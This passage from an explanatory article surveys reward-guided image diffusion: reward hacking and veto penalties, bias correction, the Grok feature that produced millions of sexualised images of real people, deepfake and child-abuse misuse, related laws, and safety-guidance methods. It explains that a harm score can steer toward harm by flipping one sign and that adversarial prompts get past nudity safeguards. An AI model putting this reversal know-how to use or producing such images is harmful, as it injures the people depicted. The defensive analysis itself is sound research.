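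Stopping training early is much simpler, but somebody must still judge when quality has peaked, and even the best checkpoint may not be much good. Ban and colleagues selected the best of five checkpoints in every run, which is a form of early stopping. Even so, FLUX.2 trained on the Arena reward alone barely matched the original model, and the PickScore run was already worse at the first checkpoint.

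### Rewards that detect known faults

Another approach is to find out what a reward overlooks and score it separately. ArtifactReward, from Hong and colleagues, scores unrealistic artifacts by prompting an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a question about them. An automatic procedure refined the question's wording using roughly 200 labelled images. The score is the model's probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

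Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the realism of the larger Janus-Pro from 0.475 to 0.661, above its 0.547 before any training. The aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which the researchers attribute partly to less exaggerated colour. But ArtifactReward still chose the wrong image in 39 of the 202 pairs, and a model can learn to exploit any score it is trained to raise.

Ban and colleagues designed their 2026 training recipe to avoid that problem. They first added two checklists to the preference reward. One checks that the image contains everything the prompt requests. The other penalises unrequested additions, but only when the prompt calls for strict adherence. With both checklists and the Arena reward, the Gemini judge preferred the retrained FLUX.2's images to the original model's 64.2% of the time, up from 50.7% with the preference reward alone.

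The researchers then examined 205 cases in which the improved model had failed. The two recurring faults were meaningless text that nobody had asked for and photorealism where the prompt called for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They built a detector for each fault. The text detector uses a single image, while the style detector compares the new image with the original model's image for the same prompt.

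A simple design would give the model points for passing these checks. Instead, a detected fault cancels any positive preference reward. If $z$ is an image's preference reward relative to the batch average, and $v$ is 1 when a detector finds a relevant fault and 0 otherwise, training uses

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0)$$

An image with a fault no longer gets credit for a high preference score, and a clean image gets nothing extra for passing the checks, so training does not reward images that merely satisfy the detector. With the Arena reward, this veto gave a win rate of 63.5%, compared with 52.6% when passing the checks earned points. With PickScore, the win rates were 57.1% and 41.9%.

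The veto was clearly better than the additive version, but it did not raise the overall win rate above the 64.2% achieved without detectors. The model with vetoes won more often than the model without detectors on clean text and faithfulness, but less often on composition and style. Averaging the two models' weight changes raised the win rate to 66.0%. In blind votes by Arena users, FLUX.2's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 with the checklists and to 1,202 after the averaging. The final 12-point gain is smaller than the margin of error of about 13 points. The experiments used a single random seed, and no person checked the faithfulness questions.

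Vetoes cover only faults that somebody has already described. Neither detector checks for sexualised women or changes in race. The tests of these remedies measured mostly image quality and prompt-following, so a remedy could pass every test and still change who appears in the pictures.

### Correcting the reward itself

More preference data can make a reward safer to optimise, at least when the reward is used with checklists. Ban and colleagues repeated their checklist training with reward models trained on different numbers of votes. The win rate rose from 53.7% with about 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full 5.6 million. Most of the gain came by 100,000 votes, and more votes cannot remove a bias that the voters share.

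Mannering and colleagues tried to subtract such a bias directly. If $S$ is the original preference score and $A$ the predicted attractiveness of a face, the corrected score is

$$\hat S = S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

The program chooses the two constants to keep $\hat S$ close to $S$ while minimizing the information $\hat S$ carries about $A$. For faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPS version 3 from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five image generators, the corrected correlations were all 0.11 or lower.

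The correction works only as well as the network that predicts attractiveness, which agreed with human labels 81% of the time on a yes-or-no test. The researchers fitted the constants separately for each image generator and tested them on finished pictures, but did not steer a model with the corrected score. A program that did so would also be optimising against the attractiveness predictor, and could favour attractive faces that the predictor fails to recognise as attractive.

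## How can the same methods be turned to deliberate harm?

A user can also choose a harmful goal on purpose. Researchers who develop guidance methods have acknowledged this risk since at least 2023, usually in a few lines at the end of a paper. In the documented cases of abuse, however, people used simpler means: a typed request, a photo-editing feature, or a model that someone else had fine-tuned.

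### One score, two directions

Suppose a developer has a harm score $H(x_0)$ that is high for images a safeguard should prevent. Treating it as a cost or as a reward gives two tilted distributions:

$$p_{\text{avoid}}(x_0)\propto p(x_0)\,e^{-wH(x_0)},\qquad p_{\text{seek}}(x_0)\propto p(x_0)\,e^{+wH(x_0)}$$

The formulas differ by one sign, and their derivation is the same whatever $H$ measures. If every harmful image scores $h$ points higher on $H$ than every harmless image, the first formula divides the odds of a harmful image by $e^{wh}$ and the second multiplies them by the same factor.

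A corrective tool can do the opposite of what its designers want even without a change of sign. In *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance*, Razafindralambo, Precioso and colleagues (2026) tried to balance the sexes in a face generator whose unsteered output was 29.6% male, according to a classifier. Moderate guidance raised the share to 52.2%, close to their target of half. The strongest guidance they tested raised it to 88.9%, a larger imbalance than the original. Image quality also worsened at that setting, with the Fréchet inception distance rising from 22.3 to 35.1.

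Reversing a safeguard is probably harder in practice than in the algebra. A safeguard succeeds if the sampler ends up at any acceptable picture, whereas someone seeking harmful content needs a convincing picture of one particular kind. A sampler that maximises a classifier's output may only exploit the classifier's errors, so reward hacking hinders malicious users too. Withholding safeguards from publication would do little to prevent misuse, because general-purpose scores such as CLIP similarity already cover most things people can describe in words.

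### What the developers concede

Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, trained a small reward model to recognise unwanted images and steered a diffusion model away from them. In an appendix, they concede that alignment research, including their own, can be "flipped" to serve malicious ends. They add that their method is unlikely to produce harmful material that the original model could not, because they train no new capabilities into the model. They therefore consider it no riskier than other work on content filtering.

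*Diffusion Self-Guidance for Controllable Image Generation* (Epstein, Jabri and colleagues, 2023) warns of a more specific danger, that somebody could insert a public figure into a picture of illicit activity. The paper's method computes costs from the network's own internal activity, and a user can change the position, size, shape or appearance of an object in the picture. It can also copy an object's appearance from a single real photograph into a new scene, with no retraining. Epstein and colleagues avoided generating people in their experiments, and they recommend watermarks and automatic filters as further safeguards. Avoiding people limits only their own experiments. Watermarks and filters depend on whoever runs the model, so they offer little protection when that person is the one misusing it.

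Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025), in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning*, built a safeguard that steers away from concepts the user describes in words. They warn that a user with enough expertise could turn it off, and suggest that future work could train the correction into the model's weights. They acknowledge that their models may remain open to attack and misuse, but do not discuss reversing the safeguard to steer toward the described concepts. They present users' ability to define harm for themselves as a strength, but it would be just as convenient for somebody who wanted the harmful content.

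### What a model can produce and what it produces often

Guidance adds no new capability when the tilting is exact, because exact tilting only reweights what the pretrained model can already produce. But tilting can make rare content common. In the earlier example, it raised the share of one kind of content from one image in a thousand to half of the output.

Yoon and colleagues' results show how large such a change can be. In one test, they used the ImageNet category for the tench, a fish that mostly appears in photographs of anglers holding up their catch. Human faces appeared in 68.6% of the model's tench pictures before steering and 1.0% after, a roughly 216-fold drop in the odds.

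The paper on computing steering directions in advance reports a similar effect in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues steered a face generator toward blond men, who made up about 1% of its training photographs. Classifiers labeled 68.4% of the steered images as both blond and male. If the unsteered model also produces blond men about 1% of the time, steering multiplied the odds by about 214. The two experiments used different models and methods, and the share of the training data is only a rough guide to what an unsteered model produces. Still, they suggest that guidance can promote content about as strongly as it can suppress it.

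Steering helps a malicious user more when the model rarely produces the content they want. Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 7 seconds to make four images in Kim and colleagues' tests. At that speed, a user who wants something that appears in 1% of images would wait about three minutes on average without steering, so steering saves little time. For content that appears once in a million images, the average wait would be about 20 days. Yoon and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing for content that a model already produces fairly often.

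It is also weaker when the score brings in information that the model lacks. Wang and colleagues tested this by using example photographs to steer a model trained on ImageNet toward bird species, three of which they list as absent from ImageNet. For those three, a classifier recognised the intended bird in 28.1% of images of the scarlet macaw, 3.9% of the brown-headed cowbird and 2.7% of the fairy tern. The macaw result may not show a new ability, since ImageNet has a general macaw category. The other two rates are low, but still above the roughly 0.2% expected from guessing at random among the 525 species in the bird dataset.

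Fake images of real people raise the same issue. A model may be able to draw a person in a humiliating scene without having learned what a particular private individual looks like. A user can supply this information through a cost that measures likeness to a photograph of that individual. The model might in theory have produced the same face by chance, but in practice the victim is identifiable only because the user added the cost.

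### How recent papers answer the question about safeguards

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors complete a checklist that asks whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. Kim and colleagues, whose Best-of-N Guidance steers half-finished images toward the best of the group, answered "No". They explained that safeguards are not typically considered within the scope of papers on reward guidance.

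Razafindralambo and colleagues answered that the question did not apply, because they had used standard models and similar ones were widely available. According to the checklist's instructions, that answer means the paper poses no such risks. Yet in their broader impact statement, they acknowledged that the method will "further empower malicious actors" to make fake images.

The checklist's wording partly explains these answers. One question covers the release of models and datasets, while a guidance method is a way of using an existing model. Another covers harmful uses, but its instructions exempt generic optimisation algorithms, even if they could help people train deepfake generators faster. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether a method for steering images toward any chosen score counts as generic. Two papers are too few to establish how the whole field answers, but they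 show that authors can complete the checklist without proposing any protection against misuse.

### The Grok editing feature

The largest documented case required no knowledge of diffusion. On 29 December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let people alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* describes how users could have Grok remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical limits on undressing people on 14 January.

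The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, covered 11 days and also counted sexualised images of men and children. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Scaled up to the full set, that is about 3 million images, or roughly 190 a minute.

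With a sample this large, chance alone would shift the 65% share by less than one percentage point, so most of the uncertainty comes from how the software classified the images. The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Neither study's headline figure is a count of non-consensual images, since a picture's appearance does not show whether the person in it is real or consented to the image.

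After X said it had limited access, The Star reported that people without subscriptions could still edit images and digitally undress people. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

Grok was a hosted service, and users needed only a photograph and a written request. A provider that hosts a model can prevent abuse, but the protection depends on what the provider chooses to offer and block.

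The case also shows why frequency matters more than people assume when they make the capability argument. People could already make such images with photo-editing software or specialised "nudify" apps. X built the ability into a large social network, where the results could reach an audience immediately, and millions of sexualised images followed within days.

### Prompts and shared model variants

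Some offenders have used ordinary prompts with an open-weight model. In May 2024, the US Department of Justice announced charges against a Wisconsin man, alleging that he made thousands of realistic sexual images of children by typing text prompts into Stable Diffusion.

Others use models fine-tuned to depict a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 such variants available for public download, with almost 15 million downloads in total since November 2022. The subjects ranged from celebrities to people with small followings on Instagram, and 96% of the variants targeted women. Many listings signalled that the variant was meant for intimate images. Download counts don't measure how many harmful pictures people made, but they show how widely one person's fine-tuning can spread once it is stored in a file.

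People also use fine-tuned models to make child sexual abuse material. In 2024, the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that finds such material and works to remove it, reported that offenders were sharing models fine-tuned to depict known victims of past abuse. Its analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Part of the increase could reflect where they looked, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of more than 260-fold.

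No case has come to light of an offender attaching a custom cost to a sampler, so the misuse that Pandey and colleagues warned about remains hypothetical. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that it never happens, because investigators cannot tell from a finished picture how someone steered the sampler, and they may never see the code. But offenders have little reason to use this method, because writing a cost and modifying a sampler requires technical skill, while using a prompt, an editing feature or a downloaded variant requires hardly any.

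| Case | Route | What the user needed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, from December 2025 | Editing feature in a hosted service | A photograph and a written request |
| Wisconsin prosecution, 2024 | Prompts to an open-weight model | A copy of the model |
| Variants depicting real people | Fine-tuned models | A download, or pictures of the person for whoever made the variant |
| Models depicting known abuse victims | Fine-tuned models | Access to the shared file |

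### Laws on images, tools and platforms

Lawmakers have mostly regulated the images and the services that spread them, so it rarely matters legally whether somebody made an image with a prompt, an editing tool or a cost function.

| Place | Measure | What it covers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing real or AI-made intimate images without consent; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Signed 19 May 2025; removal duty since 19 May 2026 |
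| US | DEFIANCE Act (bill) | Would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes of them | Passed by the Senate in January 2026 |
| England and Wales | Online Safety Act 2023 | Sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes | Offence in force since 31 January 2024 |
| England and Wales | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone to create one | Offence in force since February 2026 |
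| EU | Directive on violence against women | Making a sexual deepfake and releasing it publicly without consent, where serious harm is likely | Member states have until 14 June 2027 to put it into national law |
| EU | AI Act | People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial | Since 2 August 2026 |

In England and Wales, making such an image is now a crime even if nobody publishes it, but the EU directive and the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act apply only once somebody shares it. The AI Act's disclosure rule helps when the harm comes from deception, but a humiliating fake can hurt its subject even when it is labelled.

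Rules on images of children are stricter, but they also have limits. UK law has long treated a realistic fake, or "pseudo-photograph", of child abuse much like a real photograph, so making one is a crime. In February 2025, a US federal judge in the Wisconsin case dismissed the charge of possessing obscene images, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home when no real child is involved. The judge let the other charges proceed, and the government appealed the dismissal.

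Some proposals target the tools. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model optimised to create child sexual abuse material. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted to add a ban on "nudifier" systems to the AI Act. Such rules can apply to someone who shares a model variant built for abuse. They fit general guidance software less well, because the same code can restore an old photograph or generate a harmful image, depending on the cost function the user supplies.

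Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the US also opened investigations into X, the platform at the centre of the Grok case, The New York Times reported. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, began investigating X in January 2026. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X's safety account had put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. The European Commission opened a separate case on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create.

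In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) told technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce protections against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on the Grok investigation together with its review of how X handles hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that X had improved its response to such content, but that the regulator still had serious concerns about how effectively X removes it.

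## How do safeguards steer images away from harm during generation?

Most of these laws apply only once a harmful image exists. A developer can also try to prevent the image from forming by giving the sampler a cost that is high for harmful pictures. This method, called safety guidance, needs a definition of harm, which may be a list of words, a set of labelled pictures or a formula.

### What an ideal safeguard would do

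Suppose every finished image is either harmful or harmless, and the cost is infinite for harmful images and zero for the rest. The tilted distribution then contains no harmful images and keeps the others in their original proportions. Let $\pi_t(x)$ be the probability that the unsteered model would turn the noisy image $x$ into a harmful picture. The factor $e^{-w\Phi}$ is 0 for harmful images and 1 for harmless ones, so its average $h_t$ is $1-\pi_t$, and the exact correction follows

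$$\nabla\log(1-\pi_t) = -\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}\,\nabla\log\pi_t$$

The gradient on the right points toward harm, and the minus sign reverses it. The fraction is the odds that the picture will turn out harmful, which are about 0.01 when the probability is 1%, 1 when it is 50%, and 9 when it is 90%. An ideal safeguard would therefore barely change a picture of a teapot but strongly steer a picture that will probably be harmful. Nobody can compute $\pi_t$ exactly for a real model, so working safeguards estimate the direction and set the strength with a rule.

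### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, define harm in words. Their method, which they first circulated in 2022, uses a list of 20 terms such as "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". At each step, the network predicts the noise three times: with the user's prompt ($\epsilon_c$), with a blank prompt ($\epsilon_\varnothing$) and with the harmful terms ($\epsilon_S$). The sampler then uses

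$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + \lambda\big[(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing) - \mu\,(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_\varnothing)\big]$$

Without the last term, this is classifier-free guidance. Subtracting the last term moves the sample away from images that match the list. The factor $\mu$ sets the strength separately for each number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min\big(1,\; s\,|\epsilon_c-\epsilon_S|\big) & \text{where } \epsilon_c-\epsilon_S<\theta\\ 0 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

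Here $s$ is a scale between 200 and 5,000, and $\theta$ is a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the safeguard act on more of the latent. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the accompanying text describes a cap at 1.)

Unlike the ideal rule, this one lets $\mu$ fall toward zero when the prompt's prediction is almost identical to the harmful one, even though the picture is then probably harmful. The large scale limits this problem. With $s=1{,}000$, the factor reaches its cap once the two predictions differ by 0.001.

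The program also waits before it intervenes so that the overall composition can form. In the stronger settings, it adds momentum, which carries part of the correction from earlier steps into later ones.

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues built I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts that people had used with Stable Diffusion. They found the prompts by searching an online collection for keywords in seven categories, including hate, self-harm and sexual content. An automatic checker rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for offensive words would miss most of them. The researchers generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it: Q16, which covers many kinds of disturbing content, or NudeNet, which detects nudity.

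| Setting | Steps before guidance starts | Threshold $\theta$ | Inappropriate images | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | 39% | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 9% | 18.76 |

The true rate at the maximum setting may be well below 9%, because the researchers estimate that Q16 wrongly flags about 9% of images. But some prompts do much worse than average. Someone who tried 25 prompts could expect at least one to produce 96% inappropriate images without the safeguard, and 60% at the maximum setting.

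The FID got worse as the safeguard got stronger. In a user study, people rated the guarded image as equal or better in quality in about 63% of judgements. The researchers read this as a slight preference for guarded images, but the 63% includes ties, so it could arise even if people had no preference.

### Filtering the prompt

A prompt can lead to a harmful picture without containing any obviously harmful word. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore changes the prompt's numerical representation before the denoiser uses it. A text encoder turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a vector. *SAFREE* uses the vectors of several harmful phrases as the columns of a matrix $C$. Their linear combinations form a harmful subspace, and the matrix $P_C=C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$ projects any vector onto it.

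To find the tokens responsible, the program leaves out one token at a time, averages the rest and measures the distance from that average to the harmful subspace. If leaving a token out puts the average unusually far away, that token was pulling the prompt toward harm. The program flags it when the distance is more than 1% above the mean for the other tokens, and replaces its vector $v$ with

$$v_{\text{safe}} = P_{\text{in}}\,(I-P_C)\,v$$

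The matrix $I-P_C$ removes the part of the vector in the harmful subspace. $P_{\text{in}}$ then projects the result onto the space spanned by the prompt's averages, so that the denoiser still receives something like an ordinary prompt. This second projection can restore a little of what the first removed.

The sampler uses the filtered prompt for only some of its steps. A formula sets the number between 5 and 9, with more steps when filtering has changed the prompt more. A further adjustment inside the network weakens some of the picture's coarse features.

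The researchers measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity. On I2P, SAFREE reduced the rate from 17.8% to 3.4%, compared with 11.5% for the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. SAFREE was much less effective on MMA-Diffusion, a set of adversarial prompts that lack explicit references to nudity, where it reduced the rate from 95.7% to 58.5%. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it only to 83.7%. On ordinary prompts, SAFREE's images matched the text almost as well as the original model's, with a CLIP score of 31.1 against 31.3. The maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored 28.5.

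SAFREE changes the prompt without using the image. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* instead adjusts the prompt's vectors according to a safety score computed on the denoised estimate of the image.

### A few minutes of human labels

Some unwanted features are easier to point out than to describe. Yoon and colleagues, who wrote *Censored Sampling* in 2023, had a person label generated pictures as acceptable or unacceptable. They then trained a small reward model $r(x)$ to estimate the probability that a picture is acceptable, and steered toward the distribution

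$$p_{\text{censor}}(x)\propto p(x)\,r(x)$$

This is a tilted distribution with cost $-\log r(x)$. If the reward model is also trained on noisy images, it estimates $1-\pi_t$ directly, and its gradient gives the ideal correction. The researchers trained it this way for handwritten digits. For the harder tasks, they adapted an existing classifier for clean images and applied it to the denoised estimate, which introduces the error common to all such shortcuts.

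With so few labels, the main risk is a reward model that misses unwanted pictures. When those pictures were rare, the researchers trained five models on the same unwanted examples and different random samples of acceptable ones. They then multiplied the five outputs, so a low score from any model could rule out a picture. When unwanted pictures were common, they repeatedly steered with the latest reward model, labelled the new pictures, including those it had misjudged, and retrained it.

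| Unwanted feature | Unwanted examples labelled | Labelling time | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | 10 | Under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 30 | About 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in pictures of tench | 30 | Up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Visibly broken bedrooms | 100 | About 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
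| Stray text in Stable Diffusion's pictures of people | 100 | Up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

Steering also worked better than filtering finished pictures with the same reward model. After the first round of labels for the tench, 17.8% of the steered pictures contained faces. When pictures that scored below 0.5 were filtered out instead, only 28% passed, and 32.0% of those contained faces.

Human annotators counted the unwanted pictures, which is stronger evidence than a classifier's labels, but the annotators were the researchers themselves. They judged the variety of the remaining pictures only by eye, so the effect on quality is unknown. None of the five tasks involved sexual or violent content, which takes many more forms than a watermark.

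### A harm score from CLIP

The safe-for-work (SFW) sampler from Carvajal Reyes and colleagues needs no labels. Its harm score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's features for the user's description of a harmful concept and those for the picture:

$$H(x)=\frac{E_{\text{img}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{text}}(c)}{\lVert E_{\text{img}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_{\text{text}}(c)\rVert}$$

At each step, the program decodes the denoised estimate into a picture and computes its score. If the score is below a threshold $\eta$, sampling continues as usual. Otherwise, the program changes the estimate to

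$$\hat x_0-\gamma\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}\log H(\hat x_0)$$

and computes the next noisy image from the result. The experiments used $\eta=0.23$ and $\gamma=75$, which the researchers chose by looking at sample pictures. The gradient stops at the denoised estimate and does not pass back through the denoiser, which saves memory. If the user lists several concepts, the program corrects for the one with the highest score.

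The researchers tested Stable Diffusion on I2P prompts from the violence, harassment and sexual categories, with about 16,000 images per setting. With the concepts "violence", "nudity", "NSFW" and "harmful", the share of images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts fell from 15.9% to 5.3%. The share that Q16 flagged fell only from 30.8% to 27.9%, and it rose when they used a different list of concepts. The evidence therefore supports the method much more strongly as a safeguard against nudity than against harm in general.

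The threshold limited the loss of aesthetic quality in ordinary pictures. The average aesthetic rating fell from 5.08 to 5.00 on everyday prompts, but from 5.09 to 4.69 on the I2P prompts.

### Subtracting the unsafe examples

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, define harm with example pictures. Their method starts from an exact identity. Because the denoised estimate is an average, it splits into a safe part and an unsafe part:

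$$\hat x_0=(1-\pi_t)\,\hat x_{\text{safe}}+\pi_t\,\hat x_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Here $\hat x_{\text{safe}}$ is the average of the safe images alone, and $\hat x_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the average of the unsafe ones. Solving for the safe average gives

$$\hat x_{\text{safe}}=\hat x_0+\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}\,\big(\hat x_0-\hat x_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

A sampler that used $\hat x_{\text{safe}}$ at every step would draw from the model's distribution with the unsafe images removed. The weight is again the odds of harm, so this formula is the ideal correction written in terms of predictions instead of gradients. In a two-dimensional demonstration, halving the correct weight let some samples into the unsafe region, while doubling it also kept samples out of the safe area around that region.

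The pretrained model supplies $\hat x_0$, but the program has to estimate the other quantities. For $\hat x_{\text{unsafe}}$, it averages the unsafe examples, weighting each in proportion to the probability that adding noise to it would produce the current noisy image. The odds are harder to estimate because their denominator would require comparing the noisy image with all of the billions of safe training images. The program therefore keeps only the numerator, which measures how close the noisy image is to the unsafe examples, and multiplies it by a constant that the developer tunes, so the resulting sampler no longer has the identity's guarantee.

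When the researchers asked an ImageNet model for chihuahuas and used chihuahuas as the unsafe set, the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the breed fell from 68% to zero. When they treated pictures of women as unsafe in a model that generates faces, the share of women fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%, whereas exact removal would have brought it close to zero.

For nudity, the researchers used 515 unsafe images made from I2P prompts. They applied the correction only in the first 22% of the noise schedule, because after that the average of the unsafe images acted like added noise and damaged fine detail. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, the correction reduced the rate of nude images from 96.2% to 63.3% alone and to 46.9% with SAFREE. It added 0.02 seconds to a generation time of about three seconds. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same identity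 to models that generate text.

### When to intervene

The restriction to early steps was a rule of thumb. Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, tried to explain it. Their method moves the sample away from unsafe examples $y_i$ along

$$\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,Z(x)\Big[x-\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i\Big]$$

The weights $w_i$ are largest for the nearest unsafe examples, and $Z$ is the average similarity between the sample and all the examples. The push therefore points away from nearby unsafe examples and weakens with distance. The researchers show that the practical version of the safe denoiser uses the same formula, up to a scaling factor, evaluated at the denoised estimate.

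They then prove a condition under which the sample is safely inside the acceptable region by some deadline $s_c$. Let time $s$ run from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, and let $\lambda(s)$ be the strength of guidance. What counts toward safety is the weighted total

$$\int_0^{s_c}\exp\!\Big(\int_u^{s_c}L(v)\,dv\Big)\,\lambda(u)\,du$$

where $L$ limits how strongly the unguided sampler moves an image toward or away from the boundary of the safe region. The exponential is largest when $u$ is small, so the same amount of guidance counts for more if the program applies it earlier.

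The proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for real models. As the unguided sampler nears the boundary between safe and unsafe images, its movement across the boundary must shrink in proportion to the remaining distance. If this held exactly, an unguided image could never cross from safe to unsafe, so every harmful image would have started on the unsafe side. The researchers call this a strong assumption. They also assume that a sample that is safe at the deadline stays safe after guidance stops.

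Their experiments are better evidence for early intervention. They moved a guidance window of fixed length through the sampling process, and nude images were least common when the window came first. Early guidance also did best when they kept its total strength constant. In a separate test, they tried to stop a model from copying its training images. Guidance at every step reduced a measure of close copying from 0.437 to 0.317 but worsened the FID from 41.2 to 43.1. Stopping the guidance early reduced copying nearly as much, to 0.328, and improved the FID to 32.4.

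Safe Latent Diffusion delays guidance because early guidance changes the image's composition, which its designers wanted to preserve. For nudity, however, changing the composition may be what makes guidance effective.

### Guarantees from barrier functions

All these methods make harmful images less common without ruling them out. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, February 2026) proposes a method with a formal guarantee, borrowed from robot control. The method starts with a function $h$ that is zero or positive for acceptable images and negative for all others. The safe set is every $x$ with $h(x)\ge 0$.

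Random noise is almost never in the safe set, and forcing it in at the first step would wreck the picture. The program therefore adds an allowance $\delta_t$ that is large enough at the start to admit the noise and shrinks to zero by the end. At each step, it does the following:

1. It runs the sampler's ordinary step, including the random noise for that step.
2. It checks whether the result satisfies $h(x_{t-1})+\delta_{t-1}\ge(1-a)\,\big(h(x_t)+\delta_t\big)$, where $a$ is a constant between 0 and 1.
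3. If not, it adds the smallest change that makes the condition true.

Finding the smallest change is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, with a closed-form solution here. Suppose the safe set contains pictures whose average brightness is at most 0.5, and the allowance currently raises the limit to 0.7. If $a=1$ and the next image would have an average brightness of 0.75, the smallest correction subtracts 0.05 from every pixel.

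In the proof, $h+\delta$ starts at or above zero by construction, and the condition keeps it there at every later step. Since the allowance $\delta$ ends at zero, the finished image has $h(x_0)\ge 0$. The program chooses the correction after the random noise is drawn, so this holds for every possible draw. The safe set can have any shape as long as it includes its boundary. Gadginmath and colleagues report that every sample satisfied its constraint in their tests on images, physical simulations and robot control. They also prove that choosing the smallest change minimises each step's contribution to a bound on the KL divergence from the original model.

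The method guarantees only that $h(x_0)\ge 0$. For a robot arm, $h$ can be the distance to a wall, which is what the designer cares about. No such formula exists for a humiliating or violent picture, so a developer would have to use something like a classifier's harm score, $H(x)$. With $h(x)=0.2-H(x)$, the method guarantees a score of at most 0.2, but the picture can still be harmful if the classifier is wrong. The method may make such errors more likely, because making the smallest change that moves an image across a classifier's boundary is also a standard way to create an adversarial example.

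Choosing the smallest change at each step can also produce worse pictures overall. *AegisFlow* (2026) argues that such controllers are short-sighted and reports an example in which every trajectory stayed safe but quality fell sharply. Its method instead plans over the whole trajectory, using a cost that rises to infinity at the edge of the safe set. This may improve the pictures, but the safety guarantee still depends on how someone defined the safe set.

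### Deciding how to intervene at each step

*Decoupled Safety Control*, also from October 2026, describes an add-on for existing safeguards. It notes that most safeguards use the same description of harm to detect a problem, choose the correction and decide when to stop. This works poorly when harmful and harmless parts of a prompt are hard to separate, as in a request for an underwear advertisement.

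At each step, the add-on uses the angles between vectors to measure how closely each possible correction matches the evidence of harm, how compatible it is with the harmless part of the prompt, and how much the directions for removing harm and preserving the prompt overlap. It rules out corrections that would damage the harmless part too much, then selects the remaining one with the strongest support from the evidence of harm. If none is left, the underlying safeguard continues without an extra correction.

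The papers on the safe denoiser, Safety-Guided Flow and Decoupled Safety Control all report the same tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The prompts come from three adversarial sets, and a picture counts as nude if NudeNet gives the nude class a probability above 0.6. The last two columns show quality on ordinary prompts, where lower FID and higher CLIP scores are better.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
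|---|---|---|---|---|---|
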